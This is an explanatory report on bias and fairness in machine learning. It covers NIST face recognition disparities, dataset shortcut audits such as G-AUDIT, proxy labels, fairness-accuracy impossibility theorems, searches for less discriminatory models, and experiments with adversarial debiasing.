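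The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software, which compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by factors below 3.

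Demographic differences in face recognition have persisted, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). *Face Recognition*, a presentation by Grother (2026) of NIST, gives an example. With one algorithm and one threshold for everybody, the false positive rate among men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on country of birth. Men in the worst-affected group were therefore about 15 times as likely to be mistaken for each other as men in the least-affected group.

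Software can also search for one face in a large collection. NIST tests this with a collection of about 350,000 people, divided into eight groups by sex and region of birth. The December 2025 edition of NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* highlights false positive rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and 19 times as high for West African women. It also highlights a result in which the rate was at most three times that of Eastern European women, so the larger differences do not seem inevitable.

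NIST warns that these ratios apply only to this gallery, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The gallery has about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. Dividing the ratios by the relative sizes of the groups leaves both East Asian and West African women with about 50 to 60 times the Eastern European rate. This adjustment is rough, since it assumes that most false matches are within a woman's own group and rise in proportion to its size. Still, it suggests that because the gallery has relatively few West African women, the unadjusted ratio greatly understates how poorly the software tells them apart.

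The result of an audit can also depend on which summary measure it uses. According to Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, the company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. NIST publishes two. One is the highest group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, and the other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Both fall as error rates become more equal, but they can rank software differently.

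Suppose that Program A makes 1 false match per 100,000 comparisons in each of seven groups and 4 in the eighth, while Program B makes 1 per 100,000 in each of four groups and 9 in each of the other four. Program B appears fairer when the highest rate is divided by the geometric mean (3 for B, 3.4 for A), but Program A appears fairer by the Gini coefficient (0.24 for A, 0.40 for B).

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the false positive rates of face recognition software can differ between groups because one is under-represented in the training images. False negatives depend strongly on the quality of the photographs. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people will photograph them at an angle. Adding faces to the training set would not change how these photographs are taken. NIST tests finished algorithms without seeing how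 developers trained them, so its results cannot show how much of any gap comes from under-representation. Measuring that would take experiments, such as training the same software on balanced data.

### Looking for shortcuts in medical data

Models can also learn from details in medical datasets that have nothing to do with the patient. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a collection of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic used a different camera and often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model trained on those images could learn to associate rulers with cancer, then do badly on photographs that patients take with their phones. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In another case, a model produced 40% more false positives on images where a clinician had marked the skin.

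Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have developed G-AUDIT, a tool for finding possible shortcuts before training (ICT&health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, July 2026). It gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex or the year of the image, separate scores for utility and detectability (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025).

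Utility is how much an attribute reveals about the label. The researchers calculate it as mutual information, MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), with an adjustment for chance. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. If every malignant lesion appeared beside a ruler and no benign one did, knowing whether a ruler was present would remove all uncertainty about the label. If rulers were equally common beside malignant and benign lesions, their utility would be zero.

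Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the data it will receive. A hospital's name may predict the diagnosis, but an image classifier can exploit this only if something in the image reveals the hospital. The researchers train a separate model to predict the attribute, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. They divide the data into parts and predict the attribute in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model makes predictions for records it was trained on.

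A disease can change the appearance of an image, so a model might identify images from the cancer clinic just by detecting cancer. To prevent this, the researchers train separate models on the malignant and benign images. They don't do this when the label depends on the data, as when a doctor's note is labelled stigmatising because of its wording, because separating the records by label could then create false associations.

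Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, using malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
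| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions were the most likely shortcuts, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. A model could still infer the original height and width even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. An audit limited to protected attributes would have missed these potential shortcuts.

The utility scores look small, so the researchers estimated how much harm a shortcut of that strength could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, gave it about the same association with malignancy, and trained a model on them. They then tested the model on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. Its AUC fell by about 0.2, a large loss. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was always detectable and its association with malignancy was completely reversed. When a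 model is moved to a new hospital, the association would more often weaken or disappear.

The researchers also examined 5,201 passages from medical records, which models had to classify for stigmatising language. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. However, about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, so a model that relied on specialty could still perform differently by race or sex.

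In 34,386 intensive care records used to predict patient deaths, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. For these records, the researchers also checked the detectability scores against a mortality model they had trained. Attributes with high scores were usually the ones they could recover from the model's internal calculations, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.92. This is good evidence that the scores identify information a model will absorb, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information to make predictions. An earlier version of the tool, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly invisible artefacts in medical images when its developers checked it against hundreds of trained models.

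G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded. If nobody noted which images contained rulers, the tool could not score rulers directly, although the clinic or camera might indirectly indicate their presence. The tool also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real medical cause. Age, for example, may help predict cancer because cancer becomes more common with age, so a specialist has to interpret the scores.

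The value of zero for skin colour means that skin colour revealed almost nothing about the diagnosis in these images. This could happen even if nearly all the patients were white, so the value does not show that the dataset includes enough people with dark skin. G-AUDIT can therefore supplement, but not replace, counts of who is in the data.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

An audit of representation also relies on the label measuring what the system is supposed to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a US health-risk algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for care. It therefore systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients, according to the summary in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*.

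Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one received $10,000 of care last year and the other received only $7,000 because she had more trouble getting appointments. Both figures are accurate, but a model trained to predict costs will rank the second patient as less in need. If patients like her are mostly Black, the model's errors will fall mostly on Black patients. Adding a million more patients like her to the dataset would reinforce the error, because their costs would also understate their needs.

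*AI-driven quality enhancement* describes the case as one of selection bias and proxy bias, but including every patient in the country in the dataset would not fix the main problem, which is that cost was the wrong outcome to predict. Evaluation on the test set would not reveal this either, because the test labels are also costs, and a model that predicted them perfectly for every group would get the highest possible score. G-AUDIT might report an association between race and cost, but it would not show that the model should have predicted a different outcome.

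An auditor would need a separate measure of health to find the fault, such as the number of chronic illnesses each patient has. If Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score, the score would underestimate Black patients' needs. The developer could then train the model on a more direct measure of illness, after checking whether missed diagnoses bias that measure too.

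## Mathematical results: when fairness must cost accuracy

Even if an audit finds that a lender's data are representative and its labels correctly record who would repay, making the lender's decisions more equal can still reduce their accuracy. Researchers have proved that any algorithm must lose at least a certain amount of accuracy to satisfy demographic parity, but that minimum is zero for equalized odds.

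### The cost of demographic parity

In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 applicants in Group A would repay, and 30 of the 100 in Group B. A lender with a perfect predictor would approve exactly those people. To reach demographic parity, it must reverse some correct decisions. If it approves 40 people in each group, it refuses 10 repayers in Group A and lends to 10 defaulters in Group B, so 20 of its 200 decisions are wrong. Approving 50 in each group also produces 20 errors, all in Group B, and approving 30 in each produces 20, all in Group A.

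Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no method can do better. Their argument has two steps:

1. A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only because of errors. Each wrong approval adds one person to the approved, and each wrong refusal removes one. The difference between the two rates therefore cannot exceed the group's error rate.
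2. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same approval rate, s. Group A's error rate is then at least |0.5 − s| and Group B's is at least |s − 0.3|. Whatever s is, these distances add up to at least 0.2.

In general, Err(A) + Err(B) ≥ |p(A) − p(B)|, where p is the base rate and Err is the error rate. So at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 10% here. When the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is the average of the two, so it is also at least 10%.

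The bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If Group A made up 90% of applicants, the lender could keep its decisions for Group A unchanged and raise the approval rate in Group B to 50%. Only 2% of all decisions would be wrong, but the error rate in Group B would be 20%, and every error would be a loan to someone who could not repay it.

A looser target requires fewer errors. Approving 50 people in Group A and 40 in Group B would satisfy the four-fifths rule with 10 errors instead of 20. Zhao and Gordon also extended their analysis to adversarial methods, which in practice reach only approximate parity, and found that settling for approximate parity reduces the loss of accuracy but does not eliminate it.

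The bound barely constrains a weak model. The lender's actual model has error rates of 20% and 12%, which add up to 32%, already more than the required 20%. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out the exact accuracy above which the conflict begins. If both kinds of error count equally, its formula gives this lender a threshold of 90%. For any model at or below that level, including the lender's at 84%, some set of decisions equalizes approval rates with no loss of accuracy. A firm with an ordinary model therefore can't cite the theorem as proof that its disparity is unavoidable.

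However, the lender could be sure of finding those decisions only if it knew every applicant's outcome, and it knows only their features. If its model already makes the most accurate decisions that the features allow, equalising approval rates will usually make the model less accurate.

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds without losing accuracy, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. It also satisfies accuracy parity, or equal error rates, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses as an alternative for this reason. An imperfect model may still have to lose accuracy to satisfy equalized odds. For example, the lender could equalise its false positive rates by approving eight more defaulters in Group B, which would be levelling down.

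### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute about fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied that about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

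Both findings can be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with an identity that takes only a few lines to derive. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In a group of N people with base rate p:

- the number of true positives is TPR × p × N;
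- the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p) × N;
- the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV.

Dividing the second line by the first and setting the result equal to the third gives FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranged, this is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The lender's PPV and TPR are 80% in both groups. In Group A, FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%. In Group B, FPR = 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 8.6%, as in the earlier table. When PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, FPR is proportional to p/(1 − p), so the false positive rates must differ because p does.

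In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A score with equal PPV and equal true positive rates for both groups would therefore have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. When base rates differ, a model can equalize PPV, true positive rates and false positive rates only if it makes no false positives, in which case the false positive rate and false discovery rate are zero in both groups.

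Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters do too.

To check this, let x be the average score for repayers and y the average score for defaulters, in both groups. Calibration means that a group's scores average out to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). In Group A, y must equal 1 − x. In Group B, y must equal about 0.43 × (1 − x). Both can be true only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect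 or the base rates are nearly equal.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate, the share who repay. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Because of this conflict, *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) proposes that regulators limit disparities in approval and accuracy together, instead of only disparities in approval.

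These theorems rule out exact equality on every measure at once, but improving one measure need not worsen another. Suppose the lender obtains better data and now approves 45 repayers and 5 defaulters in Group A, and 27 repayers and 3 defaulters in Group B. TPR and PPV rise to 90% in both groups, and the gap in false positive rates halves, from 11.4 percentage points to 5.7. Accuracy also improves in both groups. The approval rates are still 50% and 30%, so demographic parity is no closer than before.

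### When the labels are biased

The argument so far assumes that the labels are correct. If they are biased against one group, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate, even though its accuracy measured against those labels falls.

In a new example, 600 people in Group A and 200 in Group B apply for loans. In each group, half of the applicants look strong on paper and half look weak. 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones would repay, so the most accurate rule is to approve only the strong applicants, which gives the right decision 80% of the time. But half of the repayers in Group B are wrongly recorded as defaulters, so the records show 40 repayers and 60 defaulters among the group's 100 strong applicants. A model that maximises accuracy on these records will refuse everyone in Group B.

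Suppose the model must now satisfy equal opportunity, measured on the same faulty records. Approving the strong applicants does this, because the model then approves 80% of recorded repayers in each group (240 of 300 in Group A and 40 of 50 in Group B). It can no longer refuse everyone in Group B unless it also refuses everyone in Group A, which would create far too many errors.

| Model | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
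|---|---|---|
| Approves strong applicants in Group A only | 78.8% | 72.5% |
| Approves strong applicants in both groups | 76.3% | 80.0% |

The constraint appears to lower accuracy by 2.5 percentage points but actually raises it by 7.5. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that this happens under a wide range of conditions. The constraint helps because the clerical errors affect repayers at random. The errors reduce the number of recorded repayers in Group B, but not the share of them that a given rule approves, so the best rule still satisfies the constraint.

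Let r be Group B's share of the population, η the error rate of the best rule and ν the share of Group B's repayers whom the records show as defaulters. If nobody is missing from the data, training with equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example, r is 0.25, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, so the left side is 0.40 and the condition holds. The condition is easiest to satisfy when Group B is small, because most of the data then come from Group A, whose labels are reliable. With groups of equal size and a best rule that is wrong 40% of the time, the method works only if fewer than a third of Group B's repayers are mislabelled. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that Blum and Stangl's general conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extended the result to cases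 where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'.

Other remedies fail more easily. Equalized odds would rule out the best rule in the example, because the mislabelled repayers make its false positive rate in Group B look like 40%, compared with 20% in Group A. Demographic parity can fail if repayers are missing from the data. If half of Group B's repayers are missing, a perfect rule that should approve half of the group approves only a third of those left in the data, so it appears unfair.

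Blum and Stangl found that reweighting can correct for either missing repayers or mislabelled ones, but not for every combination of faults. Suppose Group B has 200 repayers and 600 defaulters. If 400 defaulters are missing from the data and 100 repayers are recorded as defaulters, the data contain 100 recorded repayers and 300 recorded defaulters, so the recorded repayment rate is still 25%. If Group A's recorded rate is also 25%, reweighting changes nothing, even though half of Group B's repayers are mislabelled.

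The proof depends on assumptions that a lender could rarely check. The groups' true base rates must be equal, but if the labels are biased, the lender cannot use them to find out whether they are. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They give the example of alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates, but for which police arrest them at very different rates. This example is persuasive only because there is evidence other than arrests of how often each group commits these crimes.

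The best rule must also be equally accurate for both groups, which is doubtful in credit, where some groups have less credit history. Its errors and the labelling errors must not depend on the applicant's features. That assumption would fail if a loan officer mistrusted people with career breaks, because the wrong labels would cluster among them. If these assumptions were false, a lender that applied equal opportunity could lose accuracy and be unable to tell from its own records.

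### When one group's features are less informative

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that the labels are correct and the bias is in the features. They argue that past differences in opportunity can make the features a noisier measure of one group's ability, which makes it harder to tell that group's qualified members from its unqualified ones.

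In one example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, while qualified people average 4 in both. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these marks, the test wrongly rejects 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the second pass mark to 2 makes the wrongful rejection rate 2.3% in both groups, but the test then passes 16% of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, and accuracy in that group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%.

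That is a real loss of accuracy on the given data. But suppose that without historical disadvantage, unqualified people in the second group would also have averaged 0. A pass mark of 2 would then be the most accurate for both groups, and the loss would disappear. Dutta and colleagues prove that such "ideal" data always exist in their setting, and conclude that accuracy should be measured against ideal rather than biased data.

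The theorem supports that conclusion less than it may seem to. Many different ideal datasets can satisfy it, and the mathematics doesn't show which, if any, describes a world without the bias. Since an ideal dataset always exists, its existence isn't evidence that a particular dataset is biased. A lender that used a pass mark suited to the ideal data would still be lending to the actual applicants, some of whom would default.

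Collecting better features reduces the accuracy lost to fairness. Dutta and colleagues showed that a new feature helps if it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In the exam example, adding a second test on which qualified people average one point more than unqualified people would cut the lowest possible error rate in the disadvantaged group from 6.7% to 5.7%.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

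Even when the data are fixed, developers can often choose among models that predict almost equally well but differ in whom they approve. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) call this model multiplicity in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The lender's model makes 32 errors in 200 decisions, and another model could make 32 different errors that fall differently on the two groups. Developers who look only at accuracy have no reason to pick the model with the smallest disparity. They might therefore reduce the disparity without losing accuracy by comparing the models they already build while testing features and settings.

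Black and colleagues are more cautious about how large the reduction will be, because an already accurate model has few errors to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which design changes will help most, and searching takes time and money. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest that lenders with few resources compare different families of model before fine-tuning any one of them. They also warn against choosing between models on fairness measures alone, because these don't account for bias already in the data.

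Laufer and colleagues proved that the search for a less discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They also proved that a firm with full information about the population could efficiently find a model as close to the best as it liked. A real firm has only a sample, so the more serious difficulty is that a reduction in disparity may not carry over to new applicants. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with a useless rule that approves only those people in the old data who repaid, but approves every new applicant. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data.

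To test how well a simple search reduces disparity, the researchers trained 10,000 versions of each of several models, sampled up to 100 at a time, chose the one with the least disparity on one set of data and tested it on another. On Adult, a census dataset on income, the search reduced the gap in selection rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and about 1 for random forests, which average many decision trees. Performance rose slightly for random forests but fell for logistic regression. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with little initial disparity, no reduction was statistically significant, and the search picked the truly least disparate model about 1% of the time, no better than choosing one of 100 at random.

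In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025, revised May 2026), Hays, Laufer and colleagues asked when a firm can reasonably stop searching for a less discriminatory model. They retrained three kinds of model thousands of times on Adult, New York mortgage records and an employment dataset. The highest and lowest disparities were often about 20% apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the least disparate model could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

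Their stopping rule limits the expected gain from training another model by multiplying two upper limits: the chance that the next model will beat the best so far, and the most it could improve on it. After 60 models, that chance is at most about 11%, with 95% confidence. If the best model has a disparity of 10 percentage points, the expected gain is then at most 1.1 points. The actual gains were much smaller, only hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were tiny after fewer than 10. The rule is therefore conservative, and following it often means training tens of models more than necessary.

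A better model might still exist when retraining stops, because new features or more data could produce one. The experiments used samples of only 3,000 records, while lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions. Hays and colleagues expect retrained models to differ less with that much data, which would leave less to gain from retraining.

### Finite data, imperfect training and change

Blum and Stangl, like Dutta and colleagues, assume unlimited data. A real lender estimates true positive rates from a sample, so a model could satisfy equal opportunity exactly on that sample and violate it by a wide margin among new applicants. Choosing the model that looks fairest on that sample from many candidates makes this more likely.

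The recovery proofs also assume that training finds the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. In practice, training often stops at a good solution instead of the best one. A fairness method can therefore lose more accuracy than the theory requires, or lose none because the original model was less accurate than it could have been.

Finally, a fairness guarantee for one population may not hold for another. Suppose a recession lowers Group B's base rate from 30% to 20%, while the model still approves 80% of the group's repayers and 8.6% of its defaulters. The false discovery rate in Group B rises from 20% to 30%. If nothing changes in Group A, the two groups no longer have equal false discovery rates.

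## Experiments with adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other, which makes it especially vulnerable to imperfect training. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) introduced a widely used version in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. They proved that it enforces demographic parity or equalized odds if both models reach a stable solution and certain mathematical conditions hold, but they acknowledged that most neural networks do not meet those conditions, so only experiments can show how well it works in practice.

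### How the algorithm works

One model, the predictor, estimates the outcome from a person's features. The other, the adversary, estimates the protected attribute from the predictor's output. The adversary receives the predictor's score instead of the final yes-or-no decision because the algorithm requires an output that changes smoothly with the predictor's weights.

For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score. In the earlier lending example, 50 of the 80 approved applicants were in Group A, so guessing "Group A" for everyone approved would be right 62.5% of the time. Training penalises the predictor for making such guesses possible, even though the groups repay at different rates.

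For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label. The label already reflects the difference in base rates, so the prediction helps the adversary guess a person's group only if it adds information beyond the label. Among the lender's repayers, Group A makes up 62.5% of both those approved and those refused, so the decision adds no information. Among defaulters, Group A makes up 62.5% of those approved but only 38% of those refused, and training would penalise the predictor for that difference. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people with the relevant outcome, such as repayers.

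Each round of training has four steps:

1. The predictor scores a batch of people, and the adversary estimates their groups.
2. The algorithm calculates the predictor's loss, Lₚ, and the adversary's loss, Lₐ. A loss is a number that rises as predictions get worse.
3. It changes the adversary's weights to reduce Lₐ.
4. It changes the predictor's weights by a small step in the opposite direction to ∇Lₚ − proj(∇Lₚ) − α∇Lₐ.

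The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of the rates at which a loss rises as each of the predictor's weights increases. Ordinary training uses only the first term, ∇Lₚ. The projection term, proj(∇Lₚ), is the part of ∇Lₚ that lies along ∇Lₐ. Subtracting it stops the predictor from improving in ways that also help the adversary. The last term changes the predictor so that the adversary does worse, and the strength parameter α controls the size of this change.

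Suppose the predictor has two weights, ∇Lₚ is (2, 1) and ∇Lₐ is (1, 0). Ordinary training would lower both weights, and lowering the first would also reduce the adversary's loss. Subtracting the projection term, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1), so only the second weight would change. With α = 0.1, the full expression is (−0.1, 1), so the first weight rises slightly, which increases the adversary's loss. The prediction loss still falls, but only about a sixth as fast as in ordinary training. With α above 0.5, the prediction loss would rise.

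### Gradient reversal and later adjustment

Many later studies attach the adversary to an earlier part of the model, using a technique called gradient reversal. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) explain it clearly in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. An encoder turns each input, such as a CV, into a list of numbers called a representation. A classifier uses the representation to predict the outcome, and an adversary uses it to predict the protected attribute.

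A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ during backpropagation. The same training step therefore makes the adversary better at predicting the attribute and the encoder's output less useful for that prediction. The parameter λ plays the same role as α, and there is no projection term.

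If a representation really contained no information about the group, every decision computed from it would satisfy demographic parity, so the minimum loss of accuracy that Zhao and Gordon proved would also apply.

Both versions require control over training, which a bank that buys a finished model does not have. In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues instead trained a separate "adjuster" that adds a correction to each of the finished model's scores. They trained it to keep its corrections small while making the adversary's task harder. For linear regression, they proved that under certain conditions this gives the same model as adversarial debiasing. With more complex models, the two methods achieved a similar balance of fairness and accuracy on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data. If the goal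 is demographic parity, the adjuster can also learn from people whose outcomes are unknown, including refused applicants.

### The census result from 2018

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on the Adult census dataset, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They aimed for equalized odds between men and women and used logistic regression, a simple type of model, as the predictor. At first, training tended to get stuck, often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Gradually raising α while shrinking the training steps largely solved the problem.

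Accuracy on 16,281 test cases fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The counts they published also give the results for each sex:

| Measure | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False discovery rate | 27.0% | 48.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

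The debiased model came close to equalized odds, and neither remaining gap was statistically significant. But the gap in true positive rates closed almost entirely because the model recognised fewer high-earning men, down from 2,062 to 1,840 out of 3,256. It recognised 327 of 590 high-earning women, up from 325.

The gap in false positive rates closed mainly because the model made more mistakes about women. It classified 195 more women as high earners, but the number it correctly classified as high earners rose by only two. Nearly half of the women it classified as high earners were not, compared with fewer than a quarter of the men. These false discovery rates had been almost equal before debiasing. Chouldechova's identity makes a gap of this kind unavoidable, because 11% of the women and 30% of the men in the test data were high earners.

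The method has also done worse on the same dataset. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), it reached 81.6% accuracy and left a gap in selection rates of 16.3 percentage points, plus or minus 7.5. Zhang and colleagues' model had a gap of about 17 points before debiasing. The 2025 paper's own method reached 83.0% accuracy with a gap of 2.1 points. Its developers may have tuned it more carefully than they tuned adversarial debiasing, but the wide variation fits Zhang and colleagues' warning that adversarial training is "hard to get right and often touchy".

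### How much strength to use

Developers have to choose the strength of adversarial debiasing by trial and error, and a useful setting may not exist. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a September 2026 audit, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues looked for a useful setting for models that track student learning. These models predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and teaching software can use the predictions to decide what the student should practise.

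The researchers trained four types of model on two datasets. Eedi contains 15.9 million answers by 118,971 students to mathematics questions, and OULAD contains 166,875 assessments from 19,822 students at the Open University. They measured unfairness with ABROCA, the area between two groups' curves of true positive rate against false positive rate. ABROCA is zero if the model separates correct from incorrect answers equally well in both groups at every threshold.

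On Eedi, all four models predicted less accurately for students from poorer families, with an ABROCA of 0.018 to 0.023. AKT, the most accurate model, had the largest gap. Removing the part of AKT that learns how difficult each question is reduced its AUC from 0.807 to 0.766 and its ABROCA from 0.023 to 0.018, about the same as the other models. That part therefore seems to be the source of both AKT's extra accuracy and its extra unfairness.

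On OULAD, the models predicted less accurately for women. The researchers used gradient reversal at three strengths to try to narrow this gap. The table gives ABROCA, with AUC in brackets:

| Strength | DKT | DKVMN | SAKT | AKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.841) | 0.015 (0.839) | 0.019 (0.839) |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.018 (0.839) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.014 (0.838) | 0.018 (0.838) |
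| λ = 0.3 | 0.020 (0.839) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.015 (0.838) | 0.017 (0.839) |
| λ = 1 | 0.018 (0.838) | 0.018 (0.839) | 0.017 (0.837) | 0.004 (0.711) |

Weak settings changed almost nothing. At full strength, AKT's ABROCA fell to nearly zero, but its AUC dropped from 0.839 to 0.711. The fall in ABROCA could not be distinguished from chance (p = 0.20), because such an inaccurate model produces noisy curves for each group. The other three models barely changed at full strength. On Eedi, full strength lowered every model's AUC by 0.004 to 0.007 and did not reduce the gap between richer and poorer students. Reweighting didn't help on either dataset.

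The gap probably remained because hiding a student's sex does not make women's answers easier to predict. Dang and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from noisier labels or less data for some groups, and an adversary can't fix either problem. A faulty adversary is a less likely explanation, because it learned to predict sex from at least two of the models at λ = 0.1, while at full strength it did no better than chance.

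The audit has some weaknesses. The researchers tried no values of λ between 0.3 and 1, so they could have missed a useful setting for AKT. The gap between men and women on OULAD also depended on the minimum score counted as a correct answer. They used 70, but at 60 the gap was not statistically significant for any model.

Adversarial debiasing sometimes helps when its strength, λ, is set very low. In a recommendation system, which is not a high-risk use, *When Popularity Fails* (2026) reports that λ = 0.001 roughly doubled a demographic parity score while lowering overall performance by 2.1%. Results were worse at 0.01, and training became unstable at 0.1. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports that raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 in models that recognise people by their voices lowered AUC from 0.83 to 0.78. A value of λ that works in one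 system is therefore a poor guide to what will work in another.

### Whether the predictor should receive the protected attribute

Training the adversary requires data on the protected attribute, but the developer can still choose whether to give that attribute to the predictor. Zhang and colleagues used artificial data to illustrate a possible benefit of doing so. Their predictor received a group indicator r, equal to 0 or 1, and a measurement u that was on average one point higher in group 1. Ordinary training produced a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r, which favoured group 1 through both u and r. Adversarial training for demographic parity produced 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancelled the group difference in u, a correction that a predictor without r could not have made directly.

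In *Assessing the Role of Sensitive Attributes in Adversarial Debiasing*, Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues compared models with and without the sensitive attribute on 23 datasets, including credit, health and recidivism data. They trained 20 versions of each model with the attribute and 20 without it, varying only the length of training. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights each outcome equally, and fairness by ratios between groups, where 1 means equality.

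Leaving the attribute out usually worked better. Average F1 was 0.89 without it and 0.81 with it, and the average demographic parity ratio was 0.71 without it and 0.57 with it. Census Income was an exception, with a demographic parity ratio of 0.34 without the attribute and 0.79 with it. Neither approach was consistently better on the three health datasets.

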